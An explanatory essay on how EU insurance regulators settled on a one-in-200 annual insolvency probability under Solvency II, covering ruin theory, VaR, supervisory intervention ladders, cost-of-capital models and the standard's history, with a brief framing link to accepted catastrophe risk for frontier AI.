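# Choosing a tolerable probability of insolvency in insurance regulation, and what it implies for frontier AI

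## What does it mean to accept a probability of insolvency?

Insurance companies collect premiums first and pay claims later, sometimes decades later. Customers depend on the company still having the money when they claim, so governments require insurers to hold more than they expect to pay out. European Union lawmakers chose how much more by setting a maximum probability of insolvency. Under Solvency II, the rules that have governed EU insurers since 2016, each insurer must hold enough capital to keep its chance of insolvency over the next year at or below 0.5%, or one in 200. Insolvency, which actuaries also call ruin, means that an insurer's assets are worth less than its obligations.

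People who work on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) face a similar decision about how low the probability of a catastrophe has to be before going ahead is acceptable. Insurance supervisors have had to turn a probability like this into requirements for companies, and they start from the balance sheet.

### Assets, provisions and own funds

An insurer's assets are mostly investments, such as government and corporate bonds, shares, property and cash. Its liabilities include its obligations to policyholders, and the amount it sets aside for them is called technical provisions. The insurer's own funds are its assets minus its liabilities, and they absorb losses before policyholders suffer any.

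*Directive 2009/138/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2009), which created Solvency II, requires an insurer to value its assets at the price that informed and willing parties would agree on. It must value its technical provisions at the amount it would have to pay another insurer to take over all its obligations immediately. Most of that amount is the best estimate, which is the probability-weighted average of future payments and receipts, discounted to today. No other insurer would accept the obligations for their average cost alone, so the insurer adds a risk margin to pay for the capital that the new insurer would have to hold until it had met the last claim.

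Take an invented insurer, with figures in millions of euros. Its assets are worth 130. Its best estimate is 95 and its risk margin 5, so its technical provisions come to 100, and with no other debts its own funds are 30. (The full legal definition of own funds also counts subordinated loans, whose lenders rank behind policyholders, and, with the supervisor's approval, items such as guarantees that the insurer can call on when it needs them.)

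That extra 30 is there to cover worse-than-average outcomes, since the provisions already cover the average one. A 23% fall in asset values would use it up. So would a 30% rise in the cost of the obligations, perhaps because a court ruling made old claims more expensive, or a smaller change in both in the same year. The company could become insolvent without missing a payment. With assets of 98 against provisions of 100, it would count as insolvent while still having enough cash to pay claims for years.

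### Why finite capital can run out

*Regulation and Ruin Theory* traces the usual thinking about insurance regulation to a branch of actuarial mathematics, ruin theory, partly because many regulators and practitioners trained as actuaries. Its basic model carries the names of Filip Lundberg and Harald Cramér. In the form that appears in *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019), an insurer starts with a surplus $x$, earns premiums at a constant rate $c$ and pays claims that arrive at random:

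$$X_t = x + ct - \sum_{i=1}^{N_t} Y_i$$

Claims arrive independently at a steady average rate. $N_t$ is the number of claims up to time $t$, and $Y_i$ is the size of the $i$-th claim. Ruin happens at $\tau$, the first time $X_t$ drops below zero. The probability of ultimate ruin, $\psi(x) = P(\tau < \infty \mid X_0 = x)$, is the chance that ruin ever happens.

A sensible insurer charges more than the average cost of its claims, say by a proportion $\theta$. Its surplus then tends to grow, but an early run of large claims can still make it insolvent. An insurer that starts with no surplus will eventually become insolvent with probability $1/(1+\theta)$, which is 91% if it charges 10% more than the average cost of its claims.

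Starting capital helps a great deal. *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) restates Lundberg's classical bound, $\psi(x) \le e^{-Rx}$, where the constant $R$ depends on the premiums and on the distribution of claim sizes. Suppose that claims follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and that the loading is 10%. Then $R$ is 1/11, and the exact probability is $\psi(x) = \frac{1}{1.1}e^{-x/11}$. Capital worth about 57 average claims brings the chance of ever failing down to 0.5%. Another 25 brings it to 0.05%, and another 25 after that to 0.005%. The insurer can buy its way as close to zero as it likes and never get there. (Real policies have limits, so a company could in principle hold the sum of every limit it has written. Its customers might as well keep their money at home.)

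Investment losses increase the risk of ruin. *A proof of a conjecture in the Cramér-Lundberg model with investments* (2010) analyzes an insurer that invests in an asset whose price moves at random, such as a share. If claims are exponentially distributed, either the ruin probability falls only as a power of the starting capital, far more slowly than without the investment, or ruin is certain however much capital the insurer has. Which of the two applies depends on how the asset's average return compares with its volatility. *Alarm System for Insurance Companies* (2010) suggests that any such system may be bound to fail eventually if nobody intervenes, so saying that an insurer "might fail" conveys very little unless the statement specifies a period of time.

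### Horizon, Value-at-Risk and Tail Value-at-Risk

The finite-horizon version of ruin probability is $P(\tau \le T)$, the chance of ruin by time $T$. Mathematicians still study the unlimited version, as in *Insurance risk models in a heterogeneous time-dependent population* (2026), but Solvency II works with a single year. It also looks only at how that year ends. Vedani and Devineau (2012), in *Solvency assessment within the ORSA framework*, write the condition as

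$$P(NAV_1 \ge 0) \ge 99.5\%$$

where $NAV_1$, the net asset value, stands for the insurer's own funds one year from now. A company that sank below zero in June and recovered by December would satisfy this condition, although in the Cramér-Lundberg model it would count as ruined.

Turning the condition into an amount of money takes one more definition. Let $L$ be the loss of own funds over the year. For a confidence level $\alpha$, the Value-at-Risk (VaR) is

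$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \min\{\ell : P(L > \ell) \le 1 - \alpha\}$$

or in words, the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most $1-\alpha$. The European Parliament and Council set the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) equal to the VaR of an insurer's basic own funds at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. The calculation covers the policies already on the books and the new business that the insurer expects to write in the next 12 months, on the presumption that it carries on trading. If an insurer holds own funds exactly equal to its SCR, and its model of the world is right, it has a 0.5% chance of losing more than all of them.

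VaR marks where the worst 0.5% of cases begins. Tail Value-at-Risk (TVaR) is the average loss inside that worst 0.5%:

$$\mathrm{TVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

*What is a 1-in-200?* (Heath, Campbell and colleagues, 2009), a paper for a conference of general insurance actuaries, points out that two insurers can have the same VaR but very different TVaRs. Solvency II requires both to hold the same capital.

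### A worked example

The invented insurer has own funds of 30. Suppose that the change in its own funds over the coming year is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Only 0.5% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.576 standard deviations below the mean, so the 99.5% VaR is about 25.8 and the insurer meets the requirement. It would become insolvent only if it lost more than 30, or three standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.13%, or one in 740.

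Suppose the insurer moves some of its money from bonds into shares, and the standard deviation rises to 12. The VaR rises to 30.9. The value of the insurer's assets and obligations hasn't changed, so it still has capital of 30, but that is no longer enough. Its modelled chance of ruin is now 0.62%, about one in 160.

| | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Own funds | 30 | 30 |
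| 99.5% VaR (the SCR) | 25.8 | 30.9 |
| Own funds as a share of the SCR | 116% | 97% |
| Modelled chance of ruin in one year | 0.13% | 0.62% |
| 99.5% TVaR | 28.9 | 34.7 |

A rise of one fifth in volatility makes ruin more than four times as likely. Probabilities at the far end of a distribution are typically this sensitive, which is why the table uses the word "modelled". Someone who estimates the standard deviation at 10 when it is really 12 will report that an insurer comfortably meets a rule it actually breaks. The normal curve, used here for convenience, also understates how often claims from hurricanes or asbestos produce extreme years.

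### One in 200 of what?

In the preamble to the directive, the European Parliament and Council ask for enough capital that "ruin occurs no more often than once in every 200 cases". "Cases" can mean years or companies.

Read as years, the phrase describes one insurer that fails in one year out of 200. If the chance is a constant $q$ each year, and the years are independent, the probability of at least one failure within $n$ years is

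$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 0.5% this gives about 4.9% over 10 years, 22% over 50 years and 63% over 200 years. The 63% surprises people who think a "one-in-200-year event" happens in the 200th year. The average time to failure is 200 years, but the probability of failure passes one half after about 138 years, and 37% of such insurers would survive all 200 years.

Nobody can observe this. Heath and colleagues point out that 200 years before they wrote, Napoleon was taking the last lands of the Teutonic Knights, and no one then could have imagined an attack by aeroplane on a skyscraper. They add that experience affects estimates of even shorter return periods, since an underwriter who has just suffered a loss expects the next one sooner than a colleague who escaped it.

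One way to interpret a 0.5% annual probability of insolvency is that, among 200 insurers each holding just the required capital, an average of one fails per year. If failures are independent, there is a 37% chance that none fails in a particular year and a 26% chance that two or more do. If the insurers all hold the same bonds and insure the same coastline, they could all survive for 199 years and then all fail in the next. Each company's annual probability of failure is 0.5% in both cases, but a finance ministry would find the second far harder to tolerate. Heath and colleagues object to this interpretation because it overlooks events that hit a whole market.

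They settle on a third wording, that each company holds enough to withstand the next year with 99.5% probability, given the current economy and regulations. This wording best fits the legal text, which sets a one-year VaR for each insurer separately. But it makes the 0.5% probability of insolvency a judgement about one firm's near future, which no single year's outcome can confirm or refute.

The multi-year formula also assumes that an insurer starts every year with exactly the capital that gives a 0.5% chance of ruin that year, which real insurers do not. Suppose the example insurer starts with own funds of 25.8 and its annual result has a standard deviation of 10. If it loses 12 in the first year, its own funds fall to 13.8 and its chance of ruin in the second year is about 8%. If it gains 12 instead, that chance is below 0.01%. Each year's risk depends on the results of earlier years,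 so the formula's assumption of independence fails.

The chance of insolvency over ten years depends on whether the company rebuilds its capital after losses. If it keeps the same business, makes no profit on average, and raises no money from shareholders, the standard deviation of the accumulated change in its own funds after ten years is about 31.6. The chance that its own funds are below zero at that point is 21%, compared with 4.9% from the formula. A company that tops up its capital after each bad year has a chance closer to 4.9%, and one that keeps much more than its SCR should do better. The directive also requires insurers to recalculate the SCR at least once a year, and again whenever their risks change significantly.

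Insurers that plan several years ahead have to choose between two targets, which Vedani and Devineau distinguish: a probability $p$ of being solvent at each year-end, taken one at a time, or a probability $p$ of being solvent at all of them. The second is harder to achieve with the same $p$, so they advise setting $p$ below 99.5% for it. By the compounding formula, 99.5% over five years would mean a yearly chance of ruin of about 0.1%, a fifth of what the law allows.

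### Two points of intervention

Supervisors use the 0.5% as an early warning rather than as a line between safe and failed insurers. The European Parliament and Council wanted a "ladder of intervention" between the SCR and a lower limit, the Minimum Capital Requirement (MCR). An insurer that falls just below the SCR can still absorb large losses before it becomes insolvent. The second version of the example company breaches the requirement because it has own funds of 30 against an SCR of 30.9, yet its assets exceed its obligations by 30 and its modelled chance of surviving the year is 99.4%.

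*Non-Compliance with the Solvency Capital Requirement*, an article of the directive published by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), requires an insurer to tell its supervisor at once when it breaches the SCR or risks doing so within three months. The insurer then has two months to submit a realistic recovery plan and six months to restore its own funds or cut its risks, though the supervisor may extend the six months by another three. If EIOPA declares an exceptional situation, such as a sharp market crash that hits a large share of the industry, supervisors can extend the deadline by up to seven years.

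Below the MCR the timetable is much shorter. The insurer has one month to present a finance scheme and three months from the breach to get back above the limit, according to EIOPA's *Non-Compliance with the Minimum Capital Requirement*. The supervisor may also stop it from disposing freely of its assets. If the scheme is plainly inadequate, or the insurer fails to carry it out in time, the supervisor must withdraw the insurer's authorisation (EIOPA, *Withdrawal of authorisation*). An amended directive and a new one on the recovery and resolution of failing insurers apply from 30 January 2027, according to Baldauf's *Solvency II 2020 Review* (2025). The law firm Willkie expects only limited changes to the existing powers over SCR and MCR breaches (*The Insurance Recovery and Resolution Directive*, 2025).

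Insurers calculate the MCR at least every quarter with a simple formula that auditors can check, using quantities such as technical provisions and written premiums. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Minimum Capital Requirement* gives the figures. Legislators calibrated the formula to an 85% VaR over one year, limited the result to between 25% and 45% of the SCR, and set absolute minimums in euros, such as 4 million for a life insurer. For the first version of the example company, the 85% VaR is 10.4, about 40% of its SCR, which is within that range.

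That company starts the year with own funds of 30. If its SCR stays at 25.8, it has about a 34% chance of ending the year below the SCR, a 2.5% chance of ending below the MCR and a 0.13% chance of ending insolvent. The directive describes the MCR as the point below which policyholders would face an "unacceptable level of risk" if the insurer continued operating. An insurer whose own funds equal its 85% VaR has a 15% chance of exhausting them within a year, thirty times the 0.5% usually quoted for Solvency II.

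## Why do regulators accept any insolvencies at all?

EU lawmakers chose not to require enough capital to bring an insurer's yearly chance of insolvency well below 0.5%. Supervisors outside the EU also accept that some insurers will fail.

### What supervisors say

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, tells firms that "we do not seek to operate a zero-failure regime" (PRA, 2023). It cites the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, under which it is not responsible for preventing every failure. It also says that a firm's failure does not automatically mean that the regulator has failed. Professional Adviser had already reported this position in *PRA will not operate 'zero-failure' regime for insurers*, the year before the PRA replaced the Financial Services Authority.

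The Reserve Bank of New Zealand, which supervises that country's insurers, used almost the same words when it was reviewing its solvency standards during the COVID-19 pandemic. It said that its approach "does not intend to provide for a zero-failure regime" and that it has to balance soundness with efficiency. After the Canterbury earthquakes of 2010 and 2011, the New Zealand government took over the liabilities of an insurer called AMI. Insurance Day's *NZ regulator* reports the bank's warning that the government would not bail out failing insurers in the same way again.

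Australia's supervisor, APRA, gives a fuller reason. It says that ruling out failure would require such severe limits on risk-taking that financial institutions could no longer do their job in the economy. In its *2026 Statement of Intent*, APRA aims for institutions to keep their financial promises "under all reasonable circumstances", rather than in every circumstance. In its *Statement of Expectations* (2026), the Australian Government tells APRA to balance financial safety against efficiency and competition. An earlier government statement, quoted in Bright Law's *APRA responds to Government's Statement of Expectations*, went further, saying that prudential regulation "cannot and should not seek to guarantee a zero failure rate".

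None of these statements contains a number. A supervisor could make all of them while accepting an annual failure probability of one in 50 or one in 50,000. To choose between those, the supervisor needs a reason whose strength depends on the probability.

### Capital, competition and discipline

Supervisors most often cite cost as the reason for accepting some insolvencies. The Prudential Regulation Authority told British MPs in its *PRA response to the Treasury Committee's inquiry into Solvency II* (2018) that capital requirements have to balance protecting policyholders against the price of insurance, and that insurers need not hold capital against "all eventualities". The European Commission weighed the same two things when it designed Solvency II.

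Customers pay for an insurer's capital even though the insurer invests it and the shareholders still own it. Butsic (2013), in *An Economic Basis for Property-Casualty Insurance Risk-Based Capital Measures*, illustrates this with tax. Suppose a shareholder puts $100 into an insurer, which earns 6% on it and pays 30% tax on the income. The shareholder gets $4.20, but would have received $6.00 by buying the same investments directly. Customers have to make up the missing $1.80, and because the insurer also pays tax on the extra premium, it must charge them $2.57. Butsic calls this the frictional cost of capital, which also includes the cost of managers using the money badly and of regulators restricting what the insurer may do with it. It is separate from the return that shareholders expect for taking risk.

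Klein (2012), in *Principles for Insurance Regulation*, concludes that regulators should not try to minimise insolvencies, since doing so would probably cost more than it was worth. He thinks they should instead limit the social cost of insolvency, which includes losses to policyholders and third parties as well as the owners' lost investment.

Competition is a second reason. The PRA describes an effectively competitive market as one that firms enter, expand in and leave. But a firm can leave while still solvent, by selling its business or by closing to new customers and paying off its old claims. Competition is therefore a good reason to let insurers close, but a weaker reason to let them become insolvent.

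The possibility of losing their investment also discourages insurers' owners from taking large risks. *Theory of Solvency Regulation in the Property and Casualty Insurance Industry* (Munch and Smallwood, 1981) treats the risk of insolvency as something managers set so as to maximize the company's value to its owners. Owners have limited liability, so losses beyond their investment fall on other people. If a government guaranteed that no insurer would ever fail, owners could take large risks, keep the profits, and leave the losses to taxpayers.

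That is a sound argument against bailouts, but it is not a reason to prefer a 0.5% chance of insolvency to a 0.05% chance. More capital gives the owners more to lose, as the PRA told MPs, so if discipline were the only concern, the requirement should be higher. Of the three reasons, only cost can determine what probability of insolvency to accept.

### Balancing the cost of capital against the value of safety

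Butsic complains that writers on insurance capital take the confidence level as given. A 60% VaR would leave an intolerable risk of insolvency and a 99.999% VaR would be extremely expensive, so the best level must lie in between. He tries to derive it from what policyholders would want if they had to pay for the protection.

Butsic starts from the premise that people pay more for insurance than their average loss. A homeowner with a 1% chance of losing a $100,000 house has an average loss of $1,000 but would pay up to $1,500 to remove the risk. That $1,500 is the certainty equivalent of the loss. If an insurer charges $1,100, the homeowner is $400 better off, and he calls this gain the consumer value.

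For the same reason, people dislike the risk that an insurer won't pay. In another of his examples, a customer has a 2% chance of losing $1,000, and the insurer can pay only the first $900. The missing $100 costs the customer $2 on average, but someone with the risk aversion he assumes would pay $12 to have it covered.

Now let the insurer choose its capital, $C$. Customers pay a premium of $L + zC$, where $L$ is their expected claims and $z$ is the frictional cost of each unit of capital. Write $\hat{L}$ for the certainty equivalent of their claims and $\hat{D}(C)$ for the certainty equivalent of what they might lose through the insurer's default. The consumer value is

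$$V(C) = \hat{L} - \hat{D}(C) - (L + zC)$$

One more unit of capital raises the premium by $z$. It also reduces $\hat{D}$, but only in the cases where the insurer would otherwise have run out of money, because in all other cases policyholders never need it. So its value to them is the probability of ruin, after giving extra weight to bad outcomes in line with how much they mind them. Butsic calls this the adjusted ruin probability, $\hat{Q}$. Customers gain from more capital until

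$$\hat{Q} = z$$

His main example has expected claims of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, customers who would pay up to 1,100 to be rid of the claims, and a frictional cost of 5%. The table applies his formulas to several amounts of capital.

| Capital | Yearly cost of the capital | Value customers put on the default risk | Sum of the two | Value of one more unit of capital | Ordinary chance of ruin |
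|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 57.4 | 62.4 | 0.50 | 15.9% |
| 200 | 10.0 | 20.2 | 30.2 | 0.25 | 2.3% |
| 258 | 12.9 | 9.0 | 21.9 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| 300 | 15.0 | 4.4 | 19.4 | 0.08 | 0.13% |
| 331 | 16.5 | 2.5 | 19.0 | 0.05 | 0.047% |
| 400 | 20.0 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 0.013 | 0.003% |

At 200 units of capital, one more unit costs 0.05 and is worth 0.25 to customers, so the insurer should add it. At 331 units, the cost and the value are equal, and the chance of ruin is about one in 2,100. Eliminating the remaining risk would be worth only 2.5 to customers, enough to pay for about 49 more units, but in this model no finite amount of capital eliminates it.

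The total hardly changes near the optimum. An insurer with capital of 258 has the one-in-200 chance of ruin in Solvency II. Its customers are worse off by 2.9 on claims of 1,000, or about 0.3%, than they would be if it held the optimal capital. If Butsic's assumptions are roughly right, a regulator who misses the ideal probability by a factor of ten does little harm.

### What moves the optimum

However, Butsic's model needs a number for how risk-averse customers are, and he says no estimates exist for insurance policyholders. His results depend heavily on this number, as the next table shows for the same insurer. The chances of ruin in the table are calculated from his capital figures.

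| Risk aversion | Best amount of capital | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 205 | 2.0% |
| 0.010 | 247 | 0.68% |
| 0.020 | 331 | 0.047% |
| 0.040 | 504 | 0.00002% |

The best probability of ruin falls from one in 50 to about one in four million as risk aversion rises eightfold. The theory shows why the best probability isn't zero, but it can't yet justify 0.5% in particular.

Butsic's results also imply that one probability should not apply to every insurer. With the same customers and frictional cost, the best chance of ruin is 0.685% for an insurer whose claims have a standard deviation of 50, and 0.00002% for one with a standard deviation of 200. Customers of the second insurer face more variable losses, so they value its solvency more. A uniform standard requires too much capital from safe insurers and too little from risky ones, and Butsic finds that requiring too little costs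 customers far more.

Taxes and interest rates determine the frictional cost. Lowering that cost from 5% to 2% in the main example would raise the best amount of capital to 380 and reduce the chance of ruin to about one in 14,000. For American insurers, Butsic assumes an effective tax rate of 30% and interest rates between 1.5% and 6%, which give a best *adjusted* ruin probability of 0.4% to 1.8%. He considers this broadly consistent with Solvency II's 0.5%, but that figure is an ordinary probability. In his example, an adjusted probability of 5% corresponds to an ordinary one of 0.047%. He expects policy limits and guarantee schemes to close much of the gap between the two measures but does not calculate how much.

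A policyholder guarantee scheme, which pays some or all claims when an insurer fails, lowers the best amount of capital because customers lose less in an insolvency. If a scheme halves the value to customers of each extra unit of capital, the optimum moves to where $\hat{Q}$ is 10%, at a capital of about 284, and the chance of ruin rises from one in 2,100 to about one in 450. American schemes usually pay at most $300,000 per policyholder. Butsic estimates that this covers 99.5% of expected losses for customers whose claims average $1,000, but 96% for those whose claims average $5,000, so small businesses would want their insurer to hold more capital than households would.

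The scheme's money usually comes from the surviving insurers, and so from their customers. Each customer therefore has an interest in how much capital their insurer's competitors hold.

Butsic argues that even a regulator who knew the optimal level of capital should set the legal minimum below it. Insurers hold more capital than any level at which the supervisor might close them, and a supervisor with a very high minimum would also close sound companies. Most insurers may therefore have a much smaller chance of ruin than the 0.5% the law allows, and the PRA expects firms to hold more capital than it requires.

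### Customers who want certainty

Some economists think the best probability of default is zero. Their evidence comes from studies of probabilistic insurance, meaning policies that might not pay. Standard economic theory, in which people weigh each outcome by its probability, predicts that a 1% chance of non-payment should lower what people will pay for a policy by about 1%. *An incentive-compatible experiment on probabilistic insurance* (Zimmer, Gründl and colleagues, 2014) reports that people demanded a much larger discount in *Probabilistic Insurance* (Wakker, Thaler and Tversky, 1997) and in two later studies. Wakker, Thaler and Tversky found that only implausibly strong risk aversion could reconcile this with the standard theory. They explained it instead with prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities.

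Participants in those studies answered hypothetical questions, so Zimmer and colleagues repeated the exercise with real money. They asked 181 people in Germany, about two thirds of them students, to imagine inheriting a coin collection worth €800 with a 5% chance of theft. Each participant bid for four insurance policies that differed only in the chance that the insurer would pay nothing after a theft: 0%, 1%, 2% or 3%. The experimenters had sealed a secret price for each policy in an envelope. Anyone who bid at least the secret price bought the policy at that price, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the policy was worth to them. At the end, the experimenters picked one participant at random, who actually received the €800 and faced the draw for the theft.

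Thirteen people wanted no insurance. Among the other 168, the median bid was €54 for the completely safe policy and €29 for the one with a 3% chance of default. Zimmer and colleagues turned the bids into demand curves and used them in a model of an insurer that picks the price and safety level worth most to its shareholders. The last two columns show the model's results for an insurer that starts with €400 of its own money.

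| Chance of default | Average payout per policy | Median bid | Mean bid | Best price | Value to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | €40.00 | €54 | €92 | €131 | €3,785 |
| 1% | €39.60 | €49 | €69 | €110 | €2,659 |
| 2% | €39.20 | €40 | €57 | €99 | €1,958 |
| 3% | €38.80 | €29 | €46 | €85 | €1,220 |

Cutting the default risk from 1% to zero raised the company's value by 42%. A 1% chance of default on this policy costs a customer 40 cents on average, but it lowered the median bid by €5, more than twelve times as much. People evidently care about solvency far more than the average loss would justify, and this lowers the best probability of ruin.

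Whether it pushes the probability to zero depends on the cost of capital. In Butsic's model, the optimal probability of default is also zero if capital costs nothing to hold, because the insurer can then hold enough to pay the largest possible claim. In the Frankfurt model, safety is nearly free. The insurer has no competitors and charges €131 for a policy that pays out €40 on average, so its premiums would cover more than three times the theft claims it expects. Its chance of default was only 0.07% before it bought any extra protection, and eliminating that risk cost it a few cents.

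Zimmer and colleagues recognized this problem and reran the model with prices fixed at the average payout. Zero default was still best, worth €303 to shareholders compared with €272 at a 1% chance of default. (The published figures seem to charge the safest insurer a 20% fee on its extra protection and the others only 10%. Charging everyone 20% would widen the gap.) This second test is better evidence, but it still assumes that protection is cheap when the insurer rarely needs it, because the fee is a share of the average payout from that protection. An €800 layer that pays once in 10,000 years has an average payout of 8 cents a year, and a 20% fee on that is less than 2 cents. Holding the same €800 as capital at Butsic's 5% would cost €40 a year, as much as the expected theft claims. The true cost is probably between these two figures, because reinsurers, who insure insurers, can spread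 rare losses widely but also need capital and can fail.

To be certain of paying out on a single policy, an insurer would have to hold the full €800, about €760 of it from shareholders. If the shareholders' capital has a frictional cost of 5%, the policy would have to cost about €78. Most of the bidders would refuse, since the median bid for a completely safe policy was €54, but a quarter of them bid €100 or more, so some people would buy it.

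Zimmer and colleagues concede that complete certainty is prohibitively expensive in practice, and argue that customers treat a default probability very close to zero as if it were zero. If so, their result supports allowing a chance of default too small for customers to notice. It doesn't show how small that is, because the safest of their risky policies had a 1% chance of default, twice the Solvency II limit. Their customers also lost everything in a default, whereas customers of a real insurer that fails often recover part of their claims and may be covered by a guarantee scheme.

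The participants also knew the exact risk, because the experimenters printed it on the contract. In a preliminary study, the researchers gave people a rating agency's description of a BBB-rated insurer and asked them to guess its chance of default. The average guess was 8% and the median 1%, while the actual chance is about 0.3% a year. Munch and Smallwood point out that if customers could judge an insurer's safety for free, they would choose the level they wanted and regulation would have no apparent benefit. Zimmer and colleagues draw a similar lesson and recommend more disclosure. Disclosure would do little for compulsory insurance such as motor or employers' liability, because that cover protects people other than the buyer, and the PRA told MPs that many buyers will choose the cheapest policy.

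So the experiments weaken the claim that customers prefer cheap insurance to very safe insurance. But capital is still costly, and anyone who accepts this will end up tolerating a small but nonzero probability of ruin.

### When a failure is bearable

Butsic's model turns an insolvency into an amount of money, which is reasonable only if money can make up for most of the harm. When the insurer HIH collapsed in Australia in 2001, road accident victims in Queensland had to wait for operations and other treatment worth A$190 million, according to the PRA. Builders put almost A$2 billion of construction on hold while they looked for new cover. Regulators can tolerate occasional failures because several things usually limit the damage:

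- The loss has an upper bound. Policyholders can lose at most what the insurer owes them. After the near-collapse of Equitable Life, a British life insurer, the government agreed in 2010 to pay £1.5 billion in compensation. Some 37,000 of the recipients were pensioners living on annuities, who had lost about £16,500 each on average.
- Someone compensates the victims. The UK's Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which other financial firms pay for, spent £405 million over thirteen years on claims against Independent Insurance, which failed in 2001. Some of the money went to people injured at work. The scheme has limits on what it pays and whom it covers.
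- Another company can take over the policies. A customer with a valid claim needs money, but everyone else needs cover that continues, and the PRA tries to arrange this when an insurer fails. Vehicle & General had 1.2 million policyholders when it failed in 1971, and many drivers suddenly had no insurance.
- The insurer can close slowly. Its customers can't all withdraw their money in a week, as a bank's depositors can, so a supervisor can stop it from selling new policies and let it pay the old claims as they fall due. British insurers within the scope of a new PRA rule had until June 2026 to analyse how they would wind themselves up while still solvent, according to Broadstone's *PRA 2026 insurance supervision priorities* (2026).
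- Competitors survive. ICNZ (2024), which lobbies for New Zealand's insurers, argues that other companies can replace what an insurer does, whereas banks play a core role in payments. It was arguing for lighter rules than banks face, but the PRA also thinks that insurers are less prone to contagion.

Surviving insurers sell the replacement cover, take over the failed insurer's policies and pay for the compensation. When seven Japanese life insurers failed between 1997 and 2001, other companies put $7 billion into a protection fund and recovered the money through higher premiums. Even so, customers of five of the seven lost some of the value of their policies.

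An event that hits the whole industry at once is much harder to absorb. Butsic notes that most American guarantee schemes hold no money in advance and bill the solvent insurers after a failure, up to a yearly limit. A large enough catastrophe could therefore exhaust them when the most people needed them. British regulators drew a similar lesson from the 2008 financial crisis. In *Issues facing the PRA as a General Insurance supervisor*, a PRA text published by Actuarial Post, the regulator kept its policy of accepting failures but admitted that some firms "could not be allowed to fail" without an unacceptable risk of wider disruption.

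## How was one in 200 chosen for Solvency II?

In July 2005 the European Commission added a 0.5% probability of ruin to a consultation document on Solvency II, calling it a working hypothesis. The figure became law four years later. Some European regulators had been linking capital to the probability of ruin since the 1950s, using figures from 1% down to 0.03%.

### Campagne's three in 10,000

C. Campagne argued in 1948 that the size of an insurer's capital needed a scientific basis, and in 1961 he wrote a report on the subject for the OECD. *The Solvency Margin in Non-Life Insurance Companies* (De Wit and Kastelijn, 1980) reconstructs his calculation for the Netherlands. He had 53 yearly claims ratios (claims paid as a percentage of premiums) from ten companies between 1952 and 1957. They averaged 43%, and none was above 66%.

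Campagne fitted a curve to the ratios (a beta distribution, which here runs from 0 to 100%) and looked for the ratio that a company would exceed with a probability of only three in 10,000, or 0.03%. It came to 78%. Expenses took another 53% of premiums, so a company that had such a year would need to find

$$53 + 78 - 100 = 31$$

per cent of its premiums from its own capital. (De Wit and Kastelijn had to infer how much the ratios varied, and the value they inferred would put the limit nearer 73% than 78%. The original figures probably varied a little more.)

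De Wit and Kastelijn say that the European directives based their capital rules on this report. But the directives required much less than 31%. In *The Challenge of Solvency Reform for European Insurers*, Philippe Trainar of the French insurers' federation puts the requirement at no more than 16% of premiums or 23% of reserves for property and casualty insurers, and 4% of reserves for ordinary life policies. An insurer could easily check that it held these amounts, but it couldn't tell from them how likely it was to fail.

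De Wit and Kastelijn repeated the exercise with 213 ratios from 71 Dutch companies for 1976 to 1978. Claims averaged 72% of premiums, and the ratios varied about twice as much as before. Expenses had fallen to 30% of premiums.

| Accepted chance of ruin in a year | Claims ratio the insurer must withstand | Capital needed, as a share of premiums |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 115% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 126% | 56% |
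| 0.03% | 130% | 60% |

At the 0.5% that the EU later adopted, their distribution gives a margin of about 49%. The accepted probability matters less here than the data. Cutting the chance of ruin from 1% to 0.03% takes only a third more capital, whereas new Dutch figures had almost doubled the margin needed for the same 0.03%.

On these figures, an insurer holding capital equal to 16% of its premiums would lose all of it in about one year in four. Dutch insurers were surely not failing that often. Ramlau-Hansen, in *An Application of Credibility Theory to Solvency Margins*, found that the likely reason was that De Wit and Kastelijn had treated all 213 ratios as draws from one distribution, although the companies differed permanently. One company paid out between 19% and 24% of its premiums in each of the three years, and another between 95% and 100%. Pooling them implies that the first could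 easily have claims as high as the second's, relative to premiums, next year.

Ramlau-Hansen estimated a separate distribution for each company, using a curve that allows for more extreme years. At a 0.1% chance of ruin, the first company needed no capital and the second needed 121% of its premiums. When he dropped five companies with erratic records from the data, the second company's requirement fell to 69%, although nothing about that company had changed.

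Finland had gone further than its neighbours and based its legal minimum capital on a probability. The mathematician Teivo Pentikäinen, who headed its insurance department when the country passed a new insurance law in 1952, helped persuade the government to use ruin theory. The department wanted insurers to hold enough capital to keep the chance of claims exceeding premiums plus capital to about 1% or less. To keep the rule simple, it assumed insurers made no profit. It also assumed they kept half their premiums after reinsurance, so that a weak company could not reduce its requirement by reinsuring more.

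In *The Use of Risk Theory in Framing Solvency Controls*, Finkelstein recommended the Finnish method to American regulators. New York expected insurers in most lines of business to hold capital equal to half of their net premiums, because a former commissioner had noticed that companies with less tended to get into trouble in the 1930s. Finkelstein thought ruin theory could be used to estimate how much risk such a rule leaves, but not to decide how much risk to accept. That decision required weighing insolvencies against the harm that high capital requirements do to competition, which he called a policy judgement.

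### The British 99.5%

British law had also used plain percentages. Under the Companies Act 1967, according to *Assessment of Solvency*, a general insurer's assets had to exceed its liabilities by 20% of the first £2.5 million of the previous year's premiums and 10% of the rest. By 2003 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's regulator, wanted a requirement tied to risk. Its new chief executive, John Tiner, called the EU requirement "hideously low", according to Insurance Times' *while UK insurers say they will lose out to EU rivals*.

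The FSA proposed that British general insurers hold about twice as much capital as their European competitors. It blamed weak capital requirements and poor management for earlier failures. Insurance executives replied that competitors could avoid the rules by selling into Britain from another EU country, and Insurance Times reported that at least one large insurer was thinking of moving capital abroad.

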